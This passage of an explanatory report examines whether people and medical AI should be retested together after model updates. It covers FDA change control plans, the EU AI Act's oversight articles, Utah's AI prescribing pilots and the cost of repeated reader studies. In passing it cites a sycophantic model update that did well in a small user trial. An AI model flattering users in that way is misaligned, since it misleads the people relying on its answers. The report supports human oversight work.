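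Staged release, in which a few users get the update first, limits the damage from a bad update, though experiments on reliance provide no direct evidence for it. Suppose the doctor's model is used in a hospital group with 100,000 patients a month. The harmful update, which let through 10 extra errors per 1,000 patients, would add 1,000 errors a month. Giving it to only a tenth of the doctors for the first month would cut that month's extra errors to 100. But staged release also delays the benefit of a good update. If the update were the harmless kind that prevented 6 errors per 1,000 patients, the month's delay would mean 540 more errors among the other 90,000 patients.

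A staged release also needs the right measurements, because a flawed update can do well in a small user trial, as OpenAI's sycophantic update did. A hospital should decide in advance which test result would make it return to the old version, and keep that version available until the later round is complete.

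## Who has to run such tests today?

As of December 2026, neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the European Union's AI Act requires anyone to retest people and an AI together after every update. The FDA often expects such a test before an AI that helps doctors read scans goes on sale. Once it is on sale, most formal checks concern the model. Some decision support needs no FDA review.

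### Updates the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a medical device normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI can easily be such a change, so the FDA lets makers get planned updates authorised in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 version with the same title. A change control plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then update the device without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

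One example in the FDA's 2024 text is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The software's plan lets the maker retrain the model to catch more of them and make it work with new X-ray machines, but adding a function that detects collapsed lungs would need a new review. In another example, the FDA has authorised an app for doctors examining skin lesions, and offering it to patients would also need a new review. A new kind of user can therefore trigger a review, but a change in existing users' habits does not.

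For each planned change, the FDA recommends comparing the updated device with both the original and the most recent version, using pass marks set in advance. The plan should state that the maker will not release an update that fails.

Makers don't have to recheck how well users perform. The FDA recommends new user training only "if appropriate". In the feeding-tube example, the maker retests the model and updates the labelling but doesn't test radiologists again. In an appendix, the FDA lists questions for makers to consider. One is whether users need to interact with the device for the maker to evaluate it, but the FDA doesn't require a particular answer. Others are whether users can refuse an update, whether they can see which version produced a result, and whether the maker has a plan for restoring the old version.

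Such a plan might have prevented the harmful update in the earlier example, which shifted a model's errors to elderly patients, but only if it included a separate accuracy target for those patients. The FDA's appendix includes questions about high-risk groups, so a careful maker could catch this problem without testing any doctors. But a doctor may have learned to trust the model on a group that the maker didn't think to check.

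The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the recommendations as nonbinding. However, a maker that departs from an authorised plan generally puts its device in breach of federal law, so a maker that wrote a test with radiologists into its plan would have to run it.

### Where regulators want the team tested

In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. When a person works with the model, the seventh principle calls for a focus on the "Human-AI team, rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". This principle is the clearest official support for team testing, but it doesn't require a particular method or timetable.

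The FDA quoted it in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on managing AI devices from design to retirement. According to the draft, the main evidence for AI that aids decisions about medical images typically comes from reader studies, in which clinicians assess cases with and without the AI. The maker of the fracture software would therefore typically have to test both the model alone and radiologists using it.

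Expectations are looser once the device is on sale. The FDA wants makers to monitor performance, and it lists changes in users' behaviour among the possible causes of problems. It also warns that users may not notice a device getting worse if it is highly automated, or if someone else sees the patient later and learns whether the prediction was right. Yet it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, the route for devices similar to one already on the market. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approving a high-risk device.

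When Henry and Forton (2026) reviewed the document's advice on users in February 2026, it was still a draft and so did not oblige makers to do anything. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of an agenda.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observed that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing workplace. It asked the public how patterns of use affect performance over time, and which kinds of training and communication keep use safe "as systems evolve". Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request is explicitly not a policy or a proposal, so it does not require anyone to run tests.

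The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is also working on this. Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, has sections on human oversight and real-world performance.

### Decision support the FDA doesn't regulate

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions. These include that the software must not analyse medical images, which rules out the fracture AI, and that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. Software that suggests treatments from a patient's records could qualify, and the FDA would then require no test of the model or its users, before or after an update.

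In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Law firms differ on how the new guidance treats automation bias. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA no longer considers automation bias or the urgency of a decision when judging whether software only supports a professional's decision. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about automation bias and still regulates software for time-critical decisions. Both can be right, because the first describes the exemption's condition on supporting a decision and the second describes its condition on independent review.

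The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, and nobody has to check whether they do it. A doctor who can review the reasons for every recommendation may still accept most recommendations without reading the reasons, as people in many of the experiments described earlier seem to have done.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness and AI medical devices that an outside body must assess.

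Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. A provider might meet the last requirement with training materials and an on-screen warning. The article does not require anyone to measure whether users still follow wrong advice. Evidence on complacency suggests that awareness alone may do little to stop a radiologist who is short of time from doing so.

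Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. These duties don't require a hospital to test its radiologists on cases with known answers.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers where relevant, to check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider could include operators' decisions in these data, but the article doesn't specifically require a team test.

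An update requires a new formal assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count, which resembles the FDA's approach. A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. The new assessment would cover the design for human oversight again but would not necessarily involve testing operators.

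None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the Act's original starting dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, so an update could bring an older system within the Act for the first time. Meanwhile, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to evaluate devices clinically and monitor them after sale.

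| Rule or document | What needs testing | Does an update trigger a new test? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | The model; users only if the plan includes them | Yes, the tests in the plan | Nonbinding guidance, but authorised plans bind the maker |
| FDA lifecycle draft | The model, and often clinicians using it | It sets no automatic team retest | Draft when last reviewed, in February 2026 |
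| Joint principle on the human-AI team | People and the model together | It sets no timetable | Nonbinding |
| FDA decision support exemption | Nothing | No | Yes |
| FDA request for comment | Nothing | No | Not a rule |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design for oversight, with no set test of operators | A new assessment after a substantial modification | Not yet |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers monitor the system, with no set test of operators | No | Not yet |
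| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance in use, with no set team test | Monitoring continues throughout | Not yet |

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI chooses from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

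The reported thresholds are numbers of patients and don't mention the model version, so it is unclear whether Nolla would have to start the sequence again after changing the model.

A restart would matter because one model's record is weak evidence about the next. If physicians found no errors among the first 500 patients, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.6%, assuming they would have noticed any error. Without a restart, physicians would give a new model introduced for patient 501 the light checking justified by the old model's record.

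Problems can take much longer to find when physicians check only a sample of an AI's decisions. An earlier Utah pilot allows an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. If an update made the AI wrong on 2% of renewals, physicians who checked every renewal would reach the first error after 50 renewals on average. With a 10% sample, they would reach it after about 500.

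In these reviews, physicians judge the AI's decisions, so the results depend on how carefully the physicians look. The reported terms for Nolla do not include planting prescriptions with known mistakes among those reviewed. If its physicians started approving too readily, the results would look much the same as if the AI were doing well.

Utah could add a restart rule to such agreements because it negotiates them individually. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to an AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. Doctronic's agreement with the office and the state's licensing division runs for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing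 board have already raised concerns about it in a letter, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### Should repeated team tests be mandatory?

The regulators' arguments for testing the team before sale also support repeating the tests afterward. The FDA values reader studies because they show a tool's benefit "in the hands of the intended user", and that benefit can change after an update or as users form habits over a year. The joint principle's emphasis on the team should also apply after the device goes on sale. However, none of these documents calls for a mandatory test after every update.

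A duty to test people at work would also have a precedent in the EU's retraining rule for airport screeners.

Those who want lighter regulation argue that rules can hold back useful technology. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the January 2026 guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The same objection could be made to team tests, though he was not discussing them. The FDA also describes change control plans as often the least burdensome way to support repeated improvements. Delaying a good update can harm patients too, as in the earlier example of a staged release.

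Each round of testing would also take 9 to 29 radiologists a total of 60 to 193 hours, based on the estimates in the previous section. A hospital with three radiologists can't run a round that size, and a maker that updates its model every month would have to run twelve a year. Makers might respond by saving up small fixes for one large release, which could be harder for users to adjust to.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this cost. After every update, makers could run the old and new versions on archived cases. They would test the new version with people only if its new errors fell where users tend to accept the advice, or if the wording or the screen had changed. They would still need to repeat the test with people occasionally, even when nothing had changed, to detect growing complacency. This would miss some harmful updates, but it seems more practical than testing every release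 with people.

### Who should pay when the supplier changes the model?

The hospital can reasonably object to paying, since it may not have chosen the update or even known about it. The supplier decides what to change, has both versions and earns money from the product. But it can't control how busy the radiologists are or how a hospital organizes their work. The FDA accepts in its draft that makers cannot completely control the places where their devices operate.

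The AI Act would not settle this dispute. It makes the provider responsible for designing and monitoring the product, and the deployer responsible for choosing and supporting the people who oversee it. Each could meet its duties while assuming the other was watching for over-reliance.

Each hospital would spend much less time on testing if hospitals shared the work. If 200 hospitals use the same fracture software, a single 193-hour test takes less than one hour of a radiologist's time per hospital. The supplier is the obvious party to pay for a test that its update makes necessary, but it has an interest in a good result. An independent body could hold the test cases and run the sessions, much as Britain's Department for Transport approves the library of fictional threats that airports use.

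A shared test would still miss local problems, such as a night shift in which one person reads every scan. Each hospital would have to check for those itself, perhaps with a few seeded cases a week. Small hospitals could pool their results, but they could not tell from the pooled figure which of them had the problem.
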